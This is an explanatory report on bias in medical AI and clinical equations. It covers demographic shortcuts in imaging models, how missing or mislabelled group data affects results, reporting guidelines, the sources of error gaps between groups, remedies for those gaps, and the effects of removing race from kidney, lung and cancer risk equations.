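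For acne, the model was much less sensitive in older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no significant link between this gap and age encoding. They suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older people. But their evidence against a shortcut is weak. The correlation of −0.18 is nearly as strong as the −0.22 that they took as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. They also tested every network on the same patients, so the p-value depends on how many networks they trained, and training more might have brought the p-value for acne below the usual 0.05 threshold.

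The researchers also tested whether networks that detect an enlarged heart use race as a shortcut. Networks that encoded race more strongly had larger differences in error rates between Black and White patients (correlation 0.47). Some networks had smaller gaps than the original network and performed just as well. For effusion, by contrast, reducing the age encoding also lowered performance. This complicates the interpretation, because a network may have a smaller gap only because it detects disease less well.

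The test requires demographic data, a wide range of encoding and enough patients to measure the gap reliably. It can detect a shortcut but does not measure how much of the gap the shortcut causes. *ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 framework, includes several methods for detecting shortcuts in medical images, such as probes and comparisons of performance between groups.

### Missing and mislabelled groups

Hospitals often have no record of a patient's race or ethnicity. Leaving these patients out biases the comparison if the chance of having a record is related to how easy the disease is to detect. Suppose a model detects 90% of the 50 severe cases in a group and 50% of the 50 mild ones, so its true sensitivity is 70%. If all the severely ill patients have their race recorded, perhaps because they spend longer in hospital, but only half of the mild cases do, the measured sensitivity is 77%. Reporting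 patients with no recorded group as a separate category at least shows how many there are and whether the model performs differently for them.

Random mistakes in group labels usually make a gap between groups look smaller, and they distort the results for small groups most. Suppose there are 900 sick people in group A, with a sensitivity of 80%, and 100 in group B, with a sensitivity of 70%. If 5% of each group are mislabelled as the other, the group labelled B contains 95 people from B and 45 from A. Its measured sensitivity rises to 73%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to less than 7. Mistakes that are not random can create or reverse a gap, for example if staff guess the race of patients who are too ill to answer.

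### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models. Under it, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic groups. They should also describe known health inequalities, any differences in how they processed data or assessed the outcome across groups, and any method they used to make the model fairer. The checklist is a minimum reporting standard and does not specify which error to compare, how many people each group needs or how large a gap is acceptable.

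Studies of diagnostic accuracy have a separate guideline, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025). Its checklist is worded more weakly on this point, since researchers need to give details of fairness assessments only "if undertaken". They should, however, distinguish planned analyses of variability from exploratory ones.

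Researchers do not always follow published reporting checklists. A 2026 review, *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer*, assessed nine studies against the TRIPOD+AI checklist. Only one fully reported its approach to fairness, and six did not report on fairness at all. The sample is small and covers only studies of extracting data from pathology reports, so the rate may differ for models that predict risk.

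The US FDA's draft guidance asks developers for a subgroup analysis when they apply to market a device that uses AI. If they claim a particular level of performance in a subgroup, the study must be large enough to support that claim statistically. Otherwise they need only try to include "reasonable numbers" of patients from each subgroup, and the FDA gives no minimum. A developer could therefore report a sensitivity based on 60 cases, even though that is too few to rule out a 15-point gap.

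Developers without demographic data should explain why it is missing, why the evaluation is adequate without it and how they have controlled the resulting risks. The FDA also warns that poor performance in a subgroup could limit the population for which a device is suitable, and that telling users about a serious risk to a subgroup may not be enough to control it.

The FDA issued this guidance as a draft in January 2025, and even the final version will contain recommendations rather than legal requirements. The FDA put finalising it on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. It became a top priority for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

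## Why errors differ between groups, and what to do about the gap

When a validation study finds a gap too large to be due to chance, the developer has to find the cause before choosing a remedy. For example, adding X-rays of women to the training data will help if the model has learned from too few of them, but not if doctors recorded many sick women as healthy.

### Sources of error and the evidence for each

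*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides a group's average error into bias, variance and noise. Bias, in this statistical sense, comes from a model too simple to fit the group, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Variance comes from the accidents of a particular training sample, and is usually larger for a group with few people in it. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same features. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

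(B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) + (N₀ − N₁).

A developer can reduce bias and variance by changing the model or the training sample. Noise comes from the data, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that experiments often cannot estimate it directly, because nobody has the best possible model to compare with. If noise differs between groups, their expected errors can be equal only if the developer adds new information or accepts more bias or variance than the best possible model would have.

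Developers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence about where a gap comes from.

| Source of the gap | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Few training cases | The group's error keeps falling as its training sample grows |
| Noisier inputs | Repeated measurements of the same person agree less well in that group |
| Biased labels | Experts who don't know the patient's group, or a test such as a biopsy, contradict the records more often in that group |
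| A different relation between input and outcome | A model trained on that group predicts better for it than a model trained on equally many people from another group |
| Different case mix | The gap disappears after weighting the groups to have the same distribution of risk, as in the earlier clinic example |

For example, suppose a group's squared error is 9.0 with 500 training cases, 6.5 with 1,000 and 5.25 with 2,000. Each doubling of the training cases halves the error's distance from 4, so more data could bring the error close to 4 but no lower. If the other group's error is already 4, a shortage of training cases explains the whole gap, but if it is 2, more data will still leave a gap of 2.

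Noisy inputs can produce a gap in errors between groups even if the noise affects everyone equally. As *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) explains, noise flattens the slope a linear model learns, which moves its predictions towards the overall average. Suppose an outcome averages 1 in a minority group and 4 in a group twice as large, making the overall average 3, and noise flattens the slope by a quarter. Average predictions then move a quarter of the way towards 3, so the model overestimates the minority by 0.5 and underestimates the majority by 0.25 on average. More training data would not reduce these errors, but better measurements would, as would giving the model each person's group, because it could then learn each group's average.

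### Predicting behaviour from brain connectivity

In *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*, Li, Bzdok and colleagues (2022) tested several of these explanations for a gap between African American and White American participants. They used data from 948 adults in the Human Connectome Project (129 African American, 76% White) and 5,351 children in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study (635 African American, 56% White). Their models used functional connectivity between 419 brain regions to predict measures such as vocabulary, memory, personality and behaviour problems. The prediction for a new person is roughly a weighted average of the training participants' scores, giving more weight to those with similar connectivity.

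Li and colleagues limited differences in case mix by comparing errors only within matched pairs. Each pair had one African American and one White participant with similar scores, age, gender and head motion. Paired children also came from the same site and had similar head sizes and parental education. The researchers did not match adults on education and income because too few people would have remained. Matching excluded some of the least educated African Americans and the most educated White Americans, so the results may not apply to people like them.

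The researchers regressed age, gender, head motion, head size and education out of both the brain features and the scores, along with household income for the adults. They then repeated the analysis without this step. For each group they calculated

1 − (the group's mean squared error / the variance of scores in the training data).

The denominator is the same for both groups, so a lower result means larger squared errors. They also calculated the correlation between predicted and true scores, which does not detect predictions that are too high or too low for a whole group.

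Models trained on all groups, with confounds regressed out, predicted significantly better for White adults on 42 of 51 measures and for African American adults on none. Among children, they predicted significantly better for White participants on 20 of 36 measures and for African Americans on 5. Without confound regression, predictions were better for White adults on 45 measures, for White children on 20 and for African American children on 7. The gap therefore appeared with or without confound regression.

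These counts include many measures that the models could barely predict. When brain features carry almost no information about a score, a gap in squared error mostly reflects how the scores are distributed. Only 6 measures in adults and 10 in children passed the researchers' test of predictability. Of the 6 adult measures, predictions were better for White participants on 5 and for African Americans on none. Of the 10 measures in children, they were better for White participants on 4 and for African Americans on 1.

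Li and colleagues then trained new models on the children, using only African American participants, the same number of White participants, or equal numbers of both.

| Training data | Better for White participants | Better for African Americans | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 25 measures | 1 | 10 |
| Equal numbers | 22 | 5 | 9 |
| African American only | 18 | 8 | 10 |

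Li and colleagues report that training only on African Americans improved accuracy for African Americans on measures such as vocabulary and working memory. The drop in the number of measures favouring White participants was therefore not due only to worse predictions for White participants. This is evidence that the relation between connectivity and behaviour, as measured, differs between the groups. This difference cannot fully explain the gap in accuracy, because White participants still had better predictions on twice as many measures as African Americans did, even when the model was trained only on African Americans.

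The remaining gap could come from the measurements. Researchers align each scan to a standard brain template, and the common templates come mostly from people of European descent. The map of brain regions in this study also came from a mostly White sample. Some of the behavioural tests that supply the labels may be less valid for minority groups. Li and colleagues did not test these explanations.

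Compared with their predictions for White children, the models also tended to underestimate African American children's cognitive scores and overestimate their social problems and rule-breaking. A clinic that used such predictions to diagnose behavioural disorders could give African American children more false diagnoses.

### Unequal spread

In *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models*, Fields, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) propose that errors can also differ because scores or brain features vary more in one group. They studied 3,892 White and 844 Black children from ABCD. Of 36 behavioural measures, 27 varied significantly more among Black children and 3 among White children. The variance of functional connectivity features also often differed between the groups, but almost all of those differences disappeared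 after the researchers adjusted for covariates and site, equalised the group sizes and corrected for multiple tests.

The models could predict 20 of the measures. The correlation between predicted and true scores was higher in Black children for 15 of these, but squared error was higher in Black children for 18. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which group the models worked better for, depending on whether they used correlation or squared error.

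Fields and colleagues reproduced this conflict in a simulation where the outcome rises by 0.5 for each unit of the feature in both groups. The table shows the results expected from a model that has learned this relation exactly.

| | Variance of feature | Variance of outcome | Squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1 | 3 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| Second group, outcome varies more | 1 | 6 | 5.75 | 0.20 |
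| Second group, feature varies more | 2 | 3 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| Second group, both vary more | 2 | 4.5 | 4.00 | 0.33 |

Squared error and correlation are both higher in the last row than in the first group, as they were for most measures in Black children. The model's relation is correct in every row, so more training data would not close these gaps. The developer would need new features that explain the extra variation.

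Unequal variance in scores probably explains only part of Li and colleagues' results. Among their matched adults, the variance differed significantly between the groups on 13 measures. Among the matched children, it did not differ significantly on any measure, yet squared error still differed between the groups.

### People who differ from the training sample

In *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked at individual errors before looking at groups. They used functional connectivity to classify people as high or low scorers on 16 cognitive tests. The models beat chance on 14 tests but misclassified 12% to 59% of people, depending on the test and the type of scan. Models retrained on different subsets made mostly the same errors, so they were usually right about most people and usually wrong about a smaller group.

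People in the smaller group tended not to fit the sample's typical profile of a high or low scorer. In the main dataset, more educated people generally scored higher, and the models often misclassified high scorers with little education and low scorers with a lot of education. The models also often classified high scorers from racialised groups as low scorers, and low-scoring White participants as high scorers, although the models had no data on race.

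Greene and colleagues also trained models only on misclassified people. These models worked on misclassified people in another dataset but did worse than chance on everyone else. The researchers conclude that some subgroups need their own models, but the same result could occur without distinct subgroups. If a model relies on a brain feature that gives the right answer for 70% of people, it will misclassify the other 30%. A second model trained only on that 30% will learn the relation backwards, and will also work on people in another dataset whom a similar model misclassified. A clinic could not use the second model, because choosing between the two for a patient would require already knowing the patient's score. The links with education and race are more useful, since a clinic can know a patient's education and race in advance.

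Greene and colleagues warn that regressing out a confound can fail when its relation to the outcome differs between people. Suppose that, in two groups of equal size, scores rise by 2 points per year of education in the first and not at all in the second. If education is equally spread in both, a single regression across the groups subtracts 1 point per year from everyone's score. The adjusted scores still rise by 1 point per year in the first group, and now fall by 1 point per year in the second.

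Benkarim, Paquola and colleagues (2022), in *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging*, measured how far people were from the training sample in age, sex and site together. They first used logistic regression to estimate each person's propensity score,

π = P(autism diagnosis | age, sex, site),

without any brain data. They paired each autistic person with a non-autistic person who had nearly the same score, then divided the pairs into ten groups from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained models to detect autism from functional connectivity in five groups and tested them on each of the other five, for all 252 ways of choosing the training groups.

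Their measure of diversity is the average of |πᵢ − πⱼ| over all pairs of a training person i and a test person j. For example, if two training people have scores of 0.4 and 0.5 and two test people have scores of 0.6 and 0.8, the four differences average 0.25.

| Correlation between diversity and AUROC | ABIDE, 290 people | Healthy Brain Network, 126 people |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.67 | 0.41 |
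| Age, sex and site regressed out | −0.54 | 0.33 |
| ComBat for site, then age and sex regressed out | −0.60 | 0.39 |

Models did worse on people who were further from the training sample in ABIDE, a collection of autism datasets, but better on such people in the Healthy Brain Network. After matching, ABIDE had only five female participants, while the Healthy Brain Network sample was 36% female. When Benkarim and colleagues analysed each sex separately in the Healthy Brain Network, accuracy fell with distance from the training sample for both sexes.

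Accuracy may fall because autism is harder to detect in some people, rather than because they are far from the training sample. Benkarim and colleagues reproduced both patterns in simulated data by making one feature either worse or better at separating autistic from non-autistic people at extreme propensity scores. People with extreme scores tend to be furthest from the training sample. If autism is harder to detect in them, accuracy will fall as diversity increases, even for a model trained on people like them. The propensity score also hides which variable matters, because a young person at one site and an older person at another can have the same score.

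Deconfounding weakened the correlations only slightly, but the researchers had not expected much change because they had already matched autistic and non-autistic people on the same variables.

### Comparing a model with radiologists

If X-rays from one group are harder to read, radiologists should also make more mistakes in that group. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared three radiologists with CheXzero, the model trained without disease labels that also appeared in the earlier tests on Spanish X-rays. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero matched or beat the radiologists at detecting three conditions, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, but its underdiagnosis gaps between groups were larger than theirs for all three.

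This is evidence that the images alone did not cause the gaps, but the sample is small for comparing racial groups. About 5% of X-rays in the full Stanford dataset come from Black patients. At that rate, the test set would include only about 36 such X-rays, and fewer showing any one condition. The radiologists also applied their own standards for deciding whether a condition was present, while the model used one threshold chosen to balance false positives and false negatives across all patients.

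The model's errors on X-rays from Boston suggest that its scores for some groups were too far towards "healthy" for the threshold applied to everyone. It called sick people healthy more often if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40, and groups with more of this underdiagnosis tended to have less overdiagnosis. If these groups' X-rays had simply been harder to read, both error rates should have been higher.

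The researchers also tried *adding* the patient's sex, race or age group to the text prompt. This narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and for the absence of any finding, but not for pneumonia.

### Remedies that change the training

To compare several remedies on the same problem, suppose an outcome rises by 2 for each unit of a feature in group A, but only by 1 in group B. The feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups, and group A makes up 90% of the training data. Noise contributes 1.0 to the squared error in group A and 1.5 in group B. A linear model with slope b then has expected squared errors of 1 + (2 − b)² in group A and 1.5 + (b − 1)² in group B.

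| Training | Slope | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.9 | 1.01 | 2.31 | 1.30 |
| Equal total weight for each group | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Worst-group training | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 0 |
| A separate slope for each group | 2 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Worst-group training minimises the error of whichever group has the highest error. Here it closes the gap completely, but separate slopes would give both groups lower errors, so a developer who judged the models by the gap alone would choose the worse one.

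Recruiting people from group B until the groups are the same size gives a slope of 1.5, the same as weighting the groups equally. Recruiting also reduces variance, whereas weighting lowers the effective sample size, here from 1,000 people to about 360. Recruiting costs more than weighting, but it is the better remedy when the problem is too little data.

Fitting a separate slope for each group requires knowing each patient's group and having enough people in each one. Estimating the slopes is easy with one feature, but Li and colleagues' connectivity data had more than 87,000, so a model trained only on a small group could lose more from having less data than it gained from learning the right relation for that group.

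In practice, a model can be improved for one group without making it much worse for another. For example, giving extra weight to the worst-served group closed the gap between age groups in detecting an enlarged heart on X-rays from Boston.

### Better labels

None of these training methods corrects biased labels, because they all treat the recorded diagnosis as the truth. Suppose a hospital has records for 1,000 women, 100 of them with a recorded diagnosis. Experts review a random sample of 180 of the other 900 and find that 20 had the disease. That suggests about 100 missed cases, so the true rate would be about 20% instead of 10%. Because the review is small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 60 to 140 missed cases.

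If doctors missed cases at random, the developer could double the model's risk estimates for women, turning a 12% risk into 24%. If doctors missed mainly mild cases, doubling would overstate the risk of women who resemble the severe cases, and the developer would need to relabel the training data and retrain. The validation labels need correcting too. Otherwise, when the improved model flags a sick woman whose doctor missed the disease, the evaluation will count her as a false alarm.

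### Group thresholds and levelling down

Changing the threshold can narrow a gap without retraining. Suppose healthy people's scores average 0 in both groups, while sick people's average 2 in group A and 1.5 in group B, where the inputs are less informative. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for healthy and sick people in both groups. The clinic flags everyone who scores above 1.

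| | Sick people flagged, A / B | Healthy people flagged, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 1 | 84% / 69% | 16% / 16% |
| Threshold of 0.5 for group B | 84% / 84% | 16% / 31% |
| Random decisions for 22% of group A | 69% / 69% | 16% / 16% |
| Better measurements for group B | 84% / 84% | 16% / 16% |

The lower threshold closes the gap in missed disease but nearly doubles false alarms in group B. If 10% of group B are sick, it finds 15 more cases per 1,000 people but also produces 135 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if the follow-up is a blood test, but probably not if it is surgery.

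The third row achieves equalised odds by replacing some of group A's decisions with a lottery that flags 16% of people. Hardt and colleagues' method for adjusting a finished model also uses random decisions when thresholds alone cannot equalise both error rates. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) examines the moral questions about random decisions and separate thresholds for different groups.

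The levelling-down objection is that equal error rates can require a change that harms some people and helps nobody. In the third row, the clinic misses 15 more of every 100 sick people in group A, and no sick person in group B benefits. If equal error rates are what make a model fair, the objection goes, then this change makes the model fairer, which is hard to accept.

Some defenders of equal error rates reply that equality matters because of what an institution owes to the people it judges, even if an equal distribution has no value in itself. On this view, a hospital that misses disease more often in one group may be wronging that group's members, and it can recognise this without thinking that harming the other group would correct the wrong. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, a law review article, makes the weaker claim that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives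 to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness, but is not itself the unfairness. For example, the data may be biased, or the model may compound an earlier injustice. The article's preferred remedy is greater accuracy, including by letting a model use race or sex to decide how much weight to give other features, as the separate slopes do in the earlier example.

Critics of equal error rates often say that fairness requires only calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen replies that people do not consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. This reply weakens the case for calibration as the only standard, but does not answer the levelling-down objection.

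The objection seems decisive against random decisions when a clinic can follow up everyone it flags. It is weaker when appointments are scarce, because flagging fewer people in group A could free appointments for sick people in group B. A minimum standard for every group avoids much of the problem. If the clinic requires the model to find at least 80% of sick people in each group, it can lower group B's threshold to 0.66. This raises false alarms in group B to 26% and leaves group A's results unchanged.

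### Which sources of error removal can address

Removing demographic information from a model can help when the model uses the group as a shortcut, or when the disease looks different in one group's training data for reasons that will not persist. It is a poor remedy for most other sources of the gap in errors between groups.

Removing confounding signal adds no training cases, although it may stop a model from fitting accidental differences between groups in a small sample. When inputs are noisy, it can widen the gap in errors between groups. In the earlier example, where the outcome averages 1 in the minority and 4 in the majority, regressing group membership out of the feature would make the average prediction 3 in both groups. The model would overestimate the minority's outcome by 2 on average, instead of 0.5.

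If one group's labels are biased, removing group information can spread that group's error over everyone, as in the earlier example of sick women recorded as healthy. If the relation between input and outcome differs between groups, hiding the group prevents the model from learning a separate relation for each. If the groups differ only in case mix, the model may already predict everyone's risk correctly, so equalising its scores across groups would introduce errors.

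The brain-imaging studies give only indirect evidence on whether hiding race from a model narrows the gap. Li and colleagues did not regress out race, so their results do not show whether doing so would have helped. The improvement from training only on African Americans supports the opposite approach, learning from each group separately.

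## Taking race out of clinical equations

Some clinical equations use a patient's race as an input, so the estimate changes depending on whether a laboratory enters "Black" or "not Black". American medical societies have removed race from several of these equations in recent years. The effect of removal on each group is easier to see here than in a neural network, because the equations are short and researchers can run the old and new versions on the same patients.

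### Deleting a variable and removing its signal

Deleting a variable removes it from the model's inputs, but the other inputs are unchanged and may still carry information about it.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease. In group A, 90% of people live in the north of a city, compared with 10% in group B. Address is related to the disease only through group membership. A developer could handle group membership in four ways.

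| | Average predicted risk in A (30% ill) | Average predicted risk in B (10% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep group as an input | 30% | 10% |
| Drop the group term from the finished model and treat everyone as B | 10% | 10% |
| Delete group and refit the model using address | 26.4% | 13.6% |
| Delete group, regress it out of address, and refit a linear model | 20% | 20% |

In the third row, the model uses address as a proxy for group. It gives everyone in the north a risk of 28% and everyone in the south 12%, so the groups' average predictions still differ by about 13 of the original 20 points. The errors are largest for people who live where most of their group does not. For example, someone from group A in the south gets an estimate of 12% when their risk is 30%. Only the model in the fourth row removes the group signal, which makes its predictions wrong for both groups.

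When a model has many inputs, the effect of deleting one is hard to predict. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, deleted a protected attribute from models for four public policy problems. They measured fairness by comparing the share of people in need whom the model selected in each group. Deleting race from a model with 3,465 features that selected people for mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, made the selection slightly less fair on average. Deleting neighbourhood income from a model for housing inspections had no effect. In the other two problems, school dropout and funding for classroom projects, deletion reduced the disparity but did not eliminate it. Setting a separate threshold for each group consistently removed the disparities, but this requires knowing each person's group.

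### Kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) measures how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly involves giving the patient a marker substance and tracking how quickly the body clears it. Laboratories usually estimate GFR instead from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter slowly. Earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same GFR, so the standard equation from 2009 raised the estimate for Black patients by 15.9%. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg per decilitre, it is

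141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black.

A 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 gets a kidney function estimate of 62 if he is Black and 54 if he is not. An estimate below 60 is one of the criteria for chronic kidney disease, so race alone can determine whether he meets that criterion.

Some hospitals responded by dropping the last term and giving Black patients the same estimate as everyone else. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compares this with refitting the equation without race. The refitted equation gives the man in the example an estimate of 58, whatever his race. The paper also tests equations that add cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends much less on race at a given GFR.

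Inker and colleagues fitted the new creatinine equation to data from 8,254 people, 31.5% of them Black, and tested all the equations on 4,050 others, 579 of them Black, whose GFR had been measured directly. The table gives their results for Black and non-Black participants. Errors are in millilitres per minute for a standard body surface area, and a positive error means that the estimate was too high.

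| | Median error, Black / non-Black | Within 30% of measured GFR | Correct GFR category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | +3.7 / +0.5 | 85.1% / 89.5% | 63.2% / 68.5% |
| Creatinine, race term dropped | −7.1 / +0.5 | 86.4% / 89.5% | 59.2% / 68.5% |
| Creatinine, refitted without race | −3.6 / +3.9 | 87.2% / 86.5% | 61.8% / 66.7% |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, with race | +2.5 / +0.6 | 88.6% / 92.4% | 67.9% / 70.8% |
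| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race | −0.1 / +2.9 | 90.5% / 90.8% | 68.4% / 70.2% |

Dropping the race term and refitting the equation left the same 7.6-unit gap between the groups. Refitting only spread the error across both groups. It narrowed the gap in the city example because address could stand in for group, but age, sex and creatinine are poor substitutes for race. When Inker and colleagues varied the proportion of Black participants in the fitting data, the error in each group changed but the gap did not.

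The other measures are less clear. After refitting, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value became almost equal for Black and non-Black participants, but it fell by 3 points for non-Black participants and rose by only 2 for Black participants.

Underestimating a Black patient's kidney function can lead to an earlier diagnosis, but it can also lead to overdiagnosis or rule out drugs that are unsafe for people with poor kidney function. Overestimating a non-Black patient's kidney function can delay a diagnosis or lead a doctor to prescribe such a drug.

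### Lung function

In spirometry, a patient blows into a device that records how much air they can force out in one second and in total. Clinicians compare these volumes with those expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Many laboratories also adjusted these expected volumes for race. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* describes an older practice of lowering them by 12% for Black patients and 6% for Asian patients. Separate equations for each racial group, published in 2012, replaced these fixed factors but still gave expected volumes 10% to 15% lower for African Americans.

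The race-neutral replacement, GLI Global, dates from 2022. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that it is a weighted average of the race-specific equations and is "neutral" only in that nobody has to choose an equation by race.

Suppose a healthy White man of a certain age and height is expected to blow out 4.0 litres in one second, and the older practice lowers this to 3.52 litres for a Black man of the same age and height. A Black patient who manages 3.0 litres is then at 85% of the expected value. If the averaged equation expects 3.8 litres, he is at 79%. Several rules about severity and benefits have a cut-off at or near 80%, so switching equations can change what he is entitled to even though his lungs have not changed.

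The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* describes national projections from 2024 that switching to this calculator would change the result for obstructed airflow for about 3.2 million Americans. Across all kinds of breathing impairment, results would change for 12.5 million.

| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of impairment without obstruction | up 141% (2.3 million more people) | down 69% (5.4 million fewer) |
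| Adults disqualified from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Annual disability payments to veterans | up $1.1 billion | down $0.5 billion |

The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply for the job, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the estimates.

The two sets of equations were almost equally good at predicting symptoms, hospital admissions, new lung disease and death, with differences in AUROC ranging from −0.008 to 0.011. Millions of results can still change because AUROC depends only on how the equations rank people. Within a racial group, switching equations moves nearly everyone's result in the same direction, so the ranking hardly changes, but many people cross the cut-off. At the usual cut-off, for most of these outcomes, the race-neutral equations flagged a higher proportion of the Black participants who had the outcome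 and of those who did not. Both proportions fell among Hispanic and White participants.

A finding of impairment can lead to treatment or compensation, but it can also make surgeons less willing to operate. Surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a lung tumour from Black patients, which could deny some patients a cure and spare others serious complications.

### Colorectal cancer recurrence

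*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) examined a model for deciding how closely doctors should follow patients after surgery. The study used the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California. Within three years, cancer had returned in 9.5% of White patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other racial and ethnic groups.

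One version of the model left race out, and another included it and let its effect vary with cancer stage. The researchers flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 5%. They chose this low threshold because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

| Without race / with race | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.71 |
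| False negative rate | 3.1% / 7.9% | 8.3% / 7.0% | 12.0% / 9.2% | 10.0% / 1.6% |
| False positive rate | 69.1% / 64.1% | 65.0% / 74.9% | 70.0% / 75.7% | 64.4% / 81.9% |

Without race, the model missed recurrences about three or four times as often in the other groups as in White patients. Its predictions for Black patients were also poorly calibrated, too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. Including race largely corrected this.

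Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on most measures, but the evidence is more mixed. The largest gap in false positive rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 points. The gap in AUROC narrowed only by levelling down, because AUROC fell among Black patients, the group with the highest value. The largest gap in false negative rates shrank only from 8.9 to 7.6 points, with wide and overlapping intervals. Only about 60 Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients had a recurrence, so the fall in their false negative rate from 10.0% to 1.6% amounts to about five people.

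Including race mostly raised the risk estimates of minority patients and lowered those of White patients. More minority patients then crossed the threshold, which meant fewer missed recurrences and more false alarms, as with the lung equations. Net benefit weighs the two by subtracting a penalty for false alarms from the number of recurrences found. Including race raised net benefit for Hispanic patients and for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, but lowered it for Black and White patients. For Hispanic patients, following up everyone had a higher net benefit than using any of the models.

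Two versions that were more complex, including one with a separate model for each group, had lower AUROCs in every group than the model without race. Khor and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the small size of some groups.

### The argument for removal

Race is a social category that summarises a person's biology poorly. The kidney equation applied one multiplier to everyone recorded as Black, whatever their ancestry, build or diet, and offered no correct option for a patient with one Black parent. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, which draws on cases from the US veterans' health service, argues that race terms in lung equations are poor proxies for the causes of differences in lung function, including structural racism.

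Adjusting for race can also delay care. In Inker and colleagues' test, the 2009 kidney equation overestimated Black participants' GFR by 3.7 units, which makes kidney disease look milder than it is. In lung medicine, *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, from April 2025, cites evidence that race-adjusted equations can lead doctors to overlook emphysema in Black patients. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that race-neutral equations increased the number of Black people classified as having restricted lungs by nearly 40%.

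The third concern is that a formula can treat the effects of past inequity as normal. Suppose air pollution has reduced the lung capacity of many Black adults who have no diagnosed disease. If researchers measure these adults as healthy volunteers, they will set a lower standard for Black patients, and a patient with lungs damaged by pollution will appear normal. Adding more volunteers from the same neighbourhoods would make the lower standard more precise without correcting it.

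### The argument against removal

If risk differs between groups for reasons that the other inputs do not capture, a model without race will be miscalibrated for some groups, as with colorectal cancer recurrence. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (December 2025) gives another example, a model that helps to decide how often women have breast screening. With race included, the model was well calibrated in every group. Without race, it overestimated risk in some groups and underestimated it in others. It also identified fewer of the Black and Hispanic women who went on to develop advanced cancer, and more of the Asian and White women who did.

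Including race in a clinical equation can also correct for racial differences in data quality. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely to know whether a relative had had colorectal cancer and less likely to report that one had, although they developed the disease slightly more often. A reported family history multiplied the odds of colorectal cancer over ten years by 1.74 among White participants but by 0.98 among Black participants, for whom it therefore did not predict the disease.

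The model without race had to use the same multiplier for family history for everyone, 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the effect of family history vary with it, the multipliers were 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. The model without race had also underestimated Black participants' risk overall, and adding race improved calibration in both groups. The share of Black people in the half of participants at highest predicted risk rose from 66% to 74%, so more of them would qualify for early screening.

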